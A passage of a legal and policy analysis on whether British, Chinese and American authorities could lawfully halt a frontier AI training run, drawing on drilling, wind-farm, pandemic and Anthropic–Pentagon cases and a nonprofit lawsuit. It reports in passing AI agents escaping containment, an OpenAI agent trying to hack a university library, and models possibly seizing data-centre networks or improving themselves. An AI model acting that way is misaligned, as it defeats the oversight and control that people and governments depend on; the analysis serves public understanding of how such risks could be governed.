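But a company that trains its own model usually isn't acquiring anything. A developer that rents its chips might be an exception, because under the Act a person can gain control of physical property by getting the right to use it. Ministers could argue that a new lease on a British data centre counts, open a review, and make an interim order against anything that might prejudice their decision. To halt training, they would then have to argue that continuing it might prejudice that decision. This would be a very novel use of the Act, and a court might well conclude that ministers were worried about the training and not the lease.

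The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would apply to data centres more directly. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it brings them within Britain's cyber-security rules and requires companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The version the government introduced in November 2025 would also let a minister direct a regulated company to act when an actual or threatened breach of its computer systems endangers national security. A minister could probably use that power if a model had taken over part of a data centre's network. It would be much harder to use against a model still securely inside its test environment, however dangerous officials thought it was.

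Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment to the bill that would give the government an AI kill switch and the power to shut down data centres when national security was at risk (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The amendment would probably have been unnecessary if the bill already gave ministers a clear way to do both.

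The UK government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October, with detailed regulations to follow after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and penalise those that refuse. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Inspections might give officials evidence for a halt, but the power to inspect a company does not include the power to stop its work, and a model still in training has no customers whose use would bring it under the clause. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November.

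### Parliament asks for a law

In September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called on the UK government to legislate. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. It found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but that nobody coordinates their work. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators.

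That same month, more than 70 MPs and peers urged Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, to support a much stronger measure, a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The government said this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law. It also finds too few controls on training and on internal use before release. The UK AI Security Institute can test models only if developers let it, and the committee points out that it is not a regulator. If its staff found a model dangerous and the developer disagreed, they could not make the developer act.

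AI minister Kanishka Narayan had told Parliament in October that officials were still working out how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). So the government had no finished plan for the kind of emergency in which it might need its 2004 powers.

Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), the Liaison Committee's transcript, records four principles he wants other countries to adopt. The first is that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.

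When MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). He hopes the G20 countries will agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments may need to introduce safeguards sooner. President Trump may be an obstacle. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, a few hours before Burnham called there for a single set of global standards (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

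There is a reasonable case for Burnham's order of priorities. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the Commons committee says they are beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Britain also depends on their models. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and a tougher British law might increase that figure. But an international agreement doesn't change British law until Parliament legislates, so Burnham would still need a bill to let a minister stop a training run in Britain, and he has given no date for one.

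### China's rules for public services

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services with six other agencies in July 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. Officials apply this requirement to public chatbots generally, and in practice they want the process finished before launch. By the end of 2024 they had accepted filings for 302 services.

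The assessment mostly covers content. Under technical requirements from February 2024, a company had to check at least 4,000 items of its training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. Its model had to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it was supposed to refuse, many of them political. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could still pass these tests.

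If a provider breaks the rules, Chinese officials can order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also have a foreign service blocked in China.

However, Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption covers training before release and a developer's internal use of the model, and it seems to cover a Chinese model whose only customers are abroad. The Measures do regulate training data, but the regulator normally checks compliance only when a company wants to launch a model, after training it.

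### Chinese laws that might cover training

China's rules on research ethics apply earlier. Since December 2023, research that raises certain ethical risks has needed approval from an ethics committee, which can suspend or end a project it has approved. Some kinds of AI research also need a second review by outside experts, including the development of models that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous systems for use where safety is at stake. The committee's power to stop a project is one of the few written powers in any country that plainly apply during development. However, the committee usually belongs to the company or university doing the work, so it may be slow to stop an important project.

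China's emergency laws are broader. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets governments suspend business activities that could make an accident or public health emergency worse. Officials could apply that to a training run if the model had already caused an accident, but they would have to stretch the wording to apply it to one that hadn't. The Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area, with the State Council's approval, to deal with a major threat to public security. Like the American power over wire communications, this could take a model offline but leave the chips running.

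In February 2025 China revised its national emergency plan to include AI security risks. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 commits the state to monitoring AI's risks and strengthening supervision of AI. Neither change creates an express power to stop a training run. The State Council planned to propose a general AI law in 2023 and 2024 but left it out of its 2025 legislative plan.

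### Control without a written order

A Chinese official who wanted to stop a training run quickly would probably telephone the company. Regulators often summon executives for what they call a "talk", and executives know that the same officials can later refuse a licence or open an investigation. Most large private companies have a Communist Party committee. State funds also hold small stakes in some of them, including a subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and can use these stakes to appoint a director. If a developer rents its computing power from a state-owned telecoms company, officials can approach the telecoms company instead.

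Chinese authorities have already used this influence to restrict AI hardware. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips, although Beijing had not published a law banning it. The companies had been planning to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

In theory, a Chinese company can sue an agency over an unlawful order. But the Communist Party supervises the courts, and large technology companies have usually accepted their punishment. When the regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in 2022, Didi publicly thanked it. Whether a statute clearly covers training therefore matters less in China than in the United States. Officials could impose an informal halt quickly and keep it in place as long as they wanted, although outsiders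 might be unable to verify it.

### Moving the run abroad

Any government's order is strongest against companies, staff and data centres in its own territory. A state can sometimes make rules about what its companies and citizens do elsewhere, but under international law its officials cannot enter a data centre in another country and switch it off without that country's consent.

If a British minister stopped a training run in a British data centre whose American owner also had sites in Texas and Norway, the owner could copy the latest saved version of the model to one of those sites and continue there. For a model with a trillion parameters, the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training might take up 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection could transfer in about 19 minutes. The minister could ban the transfer too, but many companies automatically keep backups at a second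 site, so a copy might already be abroad.

Finding enough chips would be harder. A developer with 100,000 chips in Britain is unlikely to have as many idle in Norway, so it would have to interrupt other work there or wait months for new hardware. It would also need engineers who understood the run. The British regulations could stop staff in London from helping remotely, which would be a real problem for Google DeepMind, because much of its research team is there. But Google could give the work to its employees in California.

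The developer's home government has more influence because it can give orders to the parent company. But American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so an order under a vaguely worded law might not cover the site in Norway. Export controls avoid this problem because they can cover both saved copies and chips sent abroad. The Commerce Department can also restrict what Americans do in other countries. In October 2022 it barred US citizens and residents from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, and equipment companies withdrew American staff from Chinese factories within days.

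A developer could also try to escape a halt by moving its headquarters. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to be bought by Meta. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. A company that moves may still have founders, engineers or relatives of its staff in the country it left, and it needs a new host country willing to let the training continue.

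## How have courts treated orders that halted whole industries?

No American court has ruled on a government order to stop an AI training run, so both sides in such a case would have to rely on cases from other industries. Judges have reviewed orders that stopped oil drilling and wind-farm construction, and pandemic rules that affected much of the economy. The government lost most of these cases, sometimes because the statute did not authorize what it had done and sometimes because officials had not explained their decisions.

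### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. His order stopped work on 33 wells that already had permits, and his department stopped considering applications for new ones.

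Salazar had a statute well suited to his order. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act provides for suspending any activity under an offshore lease or permit that threatens serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment. Interior's regulations also allow a suspension so that companies can install safety equipment.

Companies that supplied ships and shipyards to the drillers sued on 7 June. Martin Feldman, a judge at the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, blocked the moratorium on 22 June, 25 days after it began. His opinion, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010), applies the APA's ban on arbitrary action, which requires an agency's decision to have a rational connection to the facts it finds.

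Feldman could not find that connection. Salazar's safety report dealt with the Deepwater Horizon and did not analyse the danger from the other rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. The report discussed the risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the moratorium applied from 500 feet. Its summary also implied that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, but eight of them said publicly that they had not. Feldman also saw no sign that Salazar had considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new safety rules, which the law allowed.

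David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, used aviation to argue the opposite. If a 747 crashed, he said, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause (Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*). The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* argues that Feldman ignored the emergency and paid little attention to Congress's express wish to let officials suspend drilling.

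Guest has a point, because nobody yet knew why the well had blown out. If the cause was common to many rigs, a clean inspection record would be little evidence that a rig was safe. The argument is stronger for aircraft of one model, such as the 737 MAX, than for rigs that differ in design and crew. Frontier developers fall in between, since they use similar training methods but different safeguards. Officials who wanted to halt all of them after an accident at one would have to show that the others probably shared the fault.

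Salazar immediately announced that he would issue a new order, so drillers had little reason to restart. The federal appeals court in New Orleans refused to reinstate the first moratorium, and on 12 July Salazar replaced it with a second, due to run until 30 November. The new order stopped mostly the same rigs, but he defined them by their type of blowout preventer, the equipment meant to seal a well in an emergency, and gave a much longer explanation. He lifted it on 12 October.

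No court blocked the second moratorium. Feldman later held the Interior Department in contempt for imposing it, as the Environmental Law Reporter records, but the appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had not forbidden a new order. Interior was also slow to issue permits, and did not approve a new well of the kind it had suspended until 28 February 2011, nine months after Salazar announced a six-month halt. The companies had won their case within weeks but gained almost no drilling time from it.

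### Stop-work orders against wind farms

In April 2025 the Interior Department stopped construction of Empire Wind, a wind farm off New York. It let work resume about a month later, after talks with the state's governor, and no judge ruled on the order.

On 22 August the Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management stopped work on Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island. The project was about 80% complete, and its owners had spent or committed roughly $5 billion. The bureau cited national security concerns but did not accuse the company of breaking any law or permit condition. Revolution Wind's *Supplemental Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the provisions the bureau cited only list what officials must consider when deciding on a project, and do not let them stop one they have already approved.

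Judge Royce Lamberth blocked the order on 22 September, after 31 days. He called it the "height of arbitrary and capricious action" (WBUR, 2025). He said the government had offered no new information to justify the order, and he cited testimony that the company was losing more than $2 million a day (Hartford Business Journal's *Judge orders Trump administration to lift Revolution Wind stop-work order*). The government did not appeal.

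Three months later Interior suspended Revolution Wind again, along with four other projects, for 90 days with an option to extend. It relied on a new classified report, according to E&E News' *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind*. Lamberth blocked the order against Revolution Wind on 12 January 2026, 21 days after the bureau issued it. Judges in three courts did the same for the other projects over the next three weeks. The order against Sunrise Wind, off Long Island, was the last to be blocked. JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026) notes that Sunrise Wind was 45% complete when work stopped.

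The government ordered Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, to stop building its last 18 turbines because it was worried about turbines in operation, which can interfere with radar. But the order let the company's 44 working turbines keep running, which Judge Brian Murphy found irrational. An AI developer could make the same argument if officials halted a training run because the public might misuse the finished model. To justify stopping the training, officials would need evidence of a danger that arises before release, such as a saved copy of the model that had escaped from a test or a plan to steal the weights.

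Officials also damaged their own case with public statements. E&E News' *Revolution Wind beats Trump in court, raising hope for other frozen projects* reports that, shortly before Lamberth's second ruling, President Trump boasted to oil executives that he had not approved "one windmill" and would keep it that way. Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* describes judges suggesting that the government was not making its security argument in good faith. Courts might be just as suspicious of an order to halt AI development if the administration had quarrelled publicly with an AI company, as this one has with Anthropic, even if its evidence of danger was sound.

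The administration is still trying to stop wind power. It dropped its appeal over a separate pause on new wind approvals in June 2026 (Farah and Clark, 2026, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*), but in October the Justice Department asked courts to revoke permits that offshore wind farms already held (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ moves to revoke offshore wind permits, potentially threatening Senate permitting bill*).

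### Evictions and vaccines

In the Supreme Court's two main pandemic cases on agency power, officials had used broad language in old statutes for a new purpose. Officials might have to do the same to halt a training run, so the cases are relevant even though neither involved a halted industry.

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned landlords across the country from evicting tenants who could not pay their rent. The CDC reasoned that evicted people would move into crowded homes and spread COVID-19. It relied on a 1944 law that lets it make regulations it considers necessary to stop disease spreading between states. The law lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, pest extermination, the destruction of infected animals or articles, and "other measures".

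The ban lasted nearly a year, apart from a gap of a few days, and Congress itself extended it for one month of that time. On 26 August 2021 the Supreme Court effectively ended it by six votes to three, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The majority held that the measures listed in the statute all deal with the disease directly, whereas evictions affect it only indirectly. Even if the text were ambiguous, the Court expected Congress to speak clearly before an agency used a power of such economic and political importance, which is the idea behind the major questions doctrine. The ban covered at least 80% of the country, and the Court saw no obvious limit to the CDC's reading of the statute, which might also have let the agency order free grocery deliveries to the sick.

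In *NFIB v. OSHA*, decided on 13 January 2022, the Court blocked a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also by six votes to three. The rule would have required employers with at least 100 staff, who together employed about 84 million people, to make their workers either get vaccinated or wear masks and take weekly tests. OSHA issued it on 5 November 2021 under a power to set emergency standards, without first consulting the public, when workers face a "grave danger" from harmful substances or new hazards. An appeals court suspended the rule the next day and another revived it in December, so OSHA had been enforcing it for only three days when the Supreme Court blocked it.

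The majority held that OSHA may regulate workplace dangers, and that Covid-19 was mostly a danger of everyday life. It also objected that the rule treated lifeguards and meatpackers alike, though their risks were very different. But it accepted that OSHA could regulate jobs with a special risk, such as research on the virus.

That exception would help a government trying to stop a training run, because the government would be regulating the activity that creates the danger. The eviction case would help the developer. The Defense Production Act's allocation power is worded about as broadly as the CDC's powers, but a court could read it in light of the rest of the Act, which is about obtaining supplies, just as the Supreme Court read the CDC's powers in light of fumigation and pest control.

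On the same day as *NFIB*, the Court voted five to four in *Biden v. Missouri* to allow another vaccine mandate. This mandate covered staff at hospitals and other facilities that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. Congress had told the health secretary to set conditions on that money to protect patients, and many of his existing conditions dealt with infection control. The Court probably would have blocked the rule if it had been a general command instead of a condition of federal funding.

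### Pausing virus research by withholding money

The government had already used funding to halt a field of research. On 17 October 2014, after several laboratory accidents involving dangerous germs, the White House announced that agencies would stop funding new projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked scientists who already had public or private grants for such work to pause voluntarily.

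Francis Collins, who then ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later said the pause initially stopped 21 projects and that the agency then exempted 10 of them. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after more than three years, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such projects before funding them.

Officials declined to fund new research, which agencies can usually do because nobody is entitled to a new grant. No statute banned the research, and officials did not have to find that there was an emergency. No court ruled on the pause. Few researchers had much reason to sue, because the pause was narrow from the start and became narrower as the NIH granted exemptions.

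This method worked because the NIH pays for so much American virology, but frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers. The government could refuse to buy from any company that continued a particular training run, and a developer that relied on defence contracts might stop. But the company could lawfully give up the contracts and finish the model, just as a virologist with private money could have continued in 2014. The threat would also take longer to work than an order, because the company could keep training the model while it decided.

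### What a lasting order would need

A halt order needs both a statute that authorises it and good evidence to support it. Salazar had clear power to suspend drilling but lost because his explanation was inadequate. The CDC had a reasonable public-health argument, but its statute did not authorise the ban. In the test case, officials might improve their explanation overnight, but they would need Congress to strengthen the statute.

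Officials would need evidence about the specific company they were stopping. An order against one developer, based on tests of saved copies of its own models, would avoid the main fault in the drilling moratorium. Halting every frontier developer would be harder to defend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed containment failures, so officials could cite each company's own record. But a developer with no known incident could quote Judge Feldman's question from the drilling case, whether all airplanes are a danger because one was.

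Judges blocked a six-month halt on drilling and a 90-day halt on wind projects, even though both were temporary, because neither had an adequate reason behind it. A short deadline can still help a little. In June 2021 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave the eviction ban in place. Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority although he thought the ban unlawful, explaining that it was due to expire within weeks and that the extra time would help officials distribute rental aid. When the CDC renewed the ban in August, he voted against it. Officials would therefore be better placed if they asked for three weeks to test a model, and said exactly what they would test, than if they asked for six months.

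Officials who order a halt should also explain why a milder measure would not do. For a training run, they might consider disconnecting the data centre from the internet, barring staff from using saved copies of the model for ordinary work, or putting government testers on site. If the danger was that the model would escape, a judge would want to know why isolating it was not enough.

An order that eventually fails in court can still give officials time. The drilling and wind orders that judges blocked had each been in force for at least 21 days, as long as officials would need in the example. But the companies did not always sue quickly. Revolution Wind waited 13 days to challenge the first order, and the judge ruled 18 days later. Courts can move much faster, as when one suspended OSHA's rule after one day. Much also depends on which legal power officials use. Most of the APA does not apply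 to export controls, so Feldman's reasoning would have done little to help Anthropic in June 2026.

### Asking a judge to order the halt

Four nonprofit groups have asked a court to impose a halt that the government has not ordered. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets judges stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

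Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, and deploying advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe, that hack other people's computers or that might escape the company's control.

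The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a community. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent's attempt to hack a university library, and Anthropic's warning to prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

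The nonprofits want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of the filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). A second order would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The first order would clearly cover a training run in progress if the company expected the new model to be more capable than its existing ones. Few of the powers available to officials extend that far.

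The groups must first show that they have standing to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a medical association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Staff time counts only if it was spent responding to the practice itself, not preparing a lawsuit.

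They must then show that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. Breaking into a computer can violate anti-hacking laws, but those laws usually require intent, and the developers did not intend the break-ins. Building a more capable model breaks no law that anyone has identified, so that claim depends on nuisance or the vaguer idea of unfairness. California courts have been fairly generous with nuisance claims. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint decades earlier. But lead paint was already poisoning children, and judges are more cautious about harm that has not happened yet.

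Even if the groups prove violations, a judge might consider the remedy too broad. Proof that OpenAI failed to contain its agents would support an order to contain them properly, or perhaps to stop certain tests, but not obviously a ban on every better model at five companies. Hetzscholdt (2026) argues in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that showing AI is dangerous does not show that the law lets a court suspend its development. California judges can also decline to act under the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to do a regulator's job. This case might, because someone would have to decide which models counted as "more capable". A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking, and the judge would have no agency to test it.

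Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported similar doubts among lawyers in September, before the groups sued. The groups' request for a complete freeze will probably fail, but a narrower order about containment or autonomous research is more plausible. A final judgment could take years, but the groups could ask for a preliminary injunction much sooner. In California, an order that forbids something normally stays in force during an appeal unless a higher court suspends it.

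According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled by 13 November. No ruling had emerged by early December. Defendants in California generally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint.

State attorneys general are asking for less, and they do not have to show financial losses of their own. Florida's request that a judge bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states that sued OpenAI in October want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). Under both requests, OpenAI could continue if it met a condition, so they are easier for a judge to grant than a freeze. The eight states' condition might still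 amount to a halt, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model is aligned.

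## On what grounds could a US company challenge an order to stop training?

A company that received an order to stop training could raise several objections in one lawsuit, and would need to win on only one of them. Its best argument would usually be that no statute gives officials the power to issue the order. It might also have a good argument that officials gave it no chance to respond. A claim for compensation would probably fail. The argument that training a model is a form of speech is the hardest to predict, because courts have barely considered it.

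### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest guide to how judges would treat an order to stop training, although it did not involve such an order. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February 2026 Amodei publicly refused to drop those bans. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

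Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national-security computer systems, and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which covers government information technology more widely. Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, and it got opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under section 3252. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond.

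Lin also held that Hegseth had exceeded his statutory authority. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read this to mean hidden interference, whereas Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. The Pentagon conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

Lin also considered the designation arbitrary. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, and Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from a different official. Two days after he described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

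On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm". But a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that they were more worried about courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war than about a "relatively contained" financial loss.

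In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found ample support for the Pentagon's fear that Claude might not perform when the military needed it. Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

The disagreement stems partly from the wording of the two statutes. Section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to portray an American company as an adversary. Judge Karen Henderson still dissented, arguing that section 4713 did not authorise the designation, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

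On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words gave a different picture of the threats the law was meant to address. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, had paused the government's appeal against the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

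The D.C. Circuit's decision would help the government less in a case about training. Judges give officials fairly wide discretion to choose suppliers, because nobody has a right to sell to the Pentagon. An order to stop training would restrict what a company does with its own computers, and officials need clearer authority for that.

### Does any law authorise the order?

If the president ordered a halt without relying on a statute, the company would cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952 President Truman told his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, because a strike threatened the supply of weapons for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the power to do so. Congress had rejected a similar power in 1947.

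Justice Robert Jackson added a test that courts still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Congress has not forbidden the president to stop a training run, but it let his power to requisition property expire in 1953 and has not passed any of the proposed shutdown bills. The company would therefore have a very strong case, unless the model was already attacking the country and the president could invoke his duty to defend it.

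The only claim Anthropic lost outright before Lin was its argument, based on *Youngstown*, that Trump had no authority to make every agency stop using its products. Lin held that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant purchasing laws only in passing and had not shown that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. A president has much stronger legal authority over what his own agencies buy than over what a private data centre runs.

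A company that won in court might not be able to resume training quickly. A trial judge ruled for the steel companies three weeks after Truman seized their mills, but an appeals court suspended the judge's order the next day. The government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June, 55 days after Truman ordered the seizure.

More likely, officials would rely on an old statute, and the company would argue that it did not extend to training. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes that argument easier. Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, whereas for 40 years they had generally accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. This would help the company in a dispute over whether "allocating" a data centre includes leaving it idle. It would help less where Congress has expressly given an official discretion, as it did in letting the president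 allocate facilities however he considers necessary or appropriate for defence. Judges must respect that grant of discretion and would decide only whether he had stayed within its limits.

The company would also invoke the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to move electricity generation away from coal, partly because the agency had claimed a transformative power under a seldom-used section of an old law. A developer could say much the same of a halt ordered under the Defense Production Act. The government would reply that a three-week order to one company is minor compared with reorganising the power industry. It could also quote Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security, although three justices relied on it in the 2026 tariff case.

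A judge would probably consider what else the government's reading of the Act would allow. If the Act lets officials stop one training run because they consider it dangerous, it presumably lets them stop every run in the country. The doctrine is therefore a serious threat to an order issued under a general emergency statute, but hardly matters if the order rests on a law that mentions training.

If the order rested on a new law, the company could instead invoke the non-delegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing over its lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it. This argument is weak, because the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for this reason in only one year, 1935, and has accepted standards as loose as "the public interest". It rejected another such challenge by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Some justices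 might vote to strike down a law that let an official stop "dangerous" AI without further explanation, but a law that defined the danger would probably survive.

### Procedure and reasons

An order to a single company is not a regulation, so the developer in the test case could not challenge it under the APA on the ground that officials had skipped public comment. It could make that argument against a general rule that stopped every frontier training run.

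Officials would then have to claim "good cause", an exception for cases in which consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts interpret it narrowly, though less so when lives are at stake. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the government could skip public consultation when it adopted rules for revoking the licences of pilots it considered a security threat. A developer would answer that officials had known about the risks of AI for years and had created the urgency by waiting. That argument would be strong if the order were based on a general fear of AI, but weak if officials issued it on the day they learnt what a saved copy of the model could do.

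The company could also challenge the reasons for the order. Courts judge an agency by the explanation it gave at the time, and its lawyers cannot repair a bad one later. Lin noticed that the Pentagon's explanation kept changing. In March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government relied on the risk that Anthropic would poison a future version. Officials would invite the same criticism if they stopped a training run because a saved copy of the model had escaped from a test, then defended the order as protection against Chinese spies.

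Another part of the APA, 5 U.S.C. 558(b), forbids agencies to issue orders or impose sanctions that the law does not authorise. Lin used it against nine agencies that had dropped Anthropic on instructions from Trump or Hegseth. A developer could use it against a department that stopped its training run solely because the president said to. APA claims would help little against an export control, which is largely exempt from the Act.

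### Notice and a hearing

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. A developer has a property interest in its chips and its partly trained model. Judges decide how much process the developer should get by weighing that interest, the risk that officials will make a mistake, and the government's reasons for moving quickly.

The risk of a mistake mattered a great deal in the San Francisco case. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works and that the company could readily have corrected the error if anyone had asked. Officials could make similar mistakes about an unfinished model if, for example, they heard that it had broken into a server but didn't know the server was part of a test.

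Courts allow the government to act before holding a hearing in a real emergency. It may freeze the money of a suspected terrorist group without warning, because the group could otherwise move it. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which officials must immediately stop mining that poses an imminent danger. The mine's owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. An order to stop a training run would be closely similar, since officials would be stopping dangerous work on private property before anyone was hurt.

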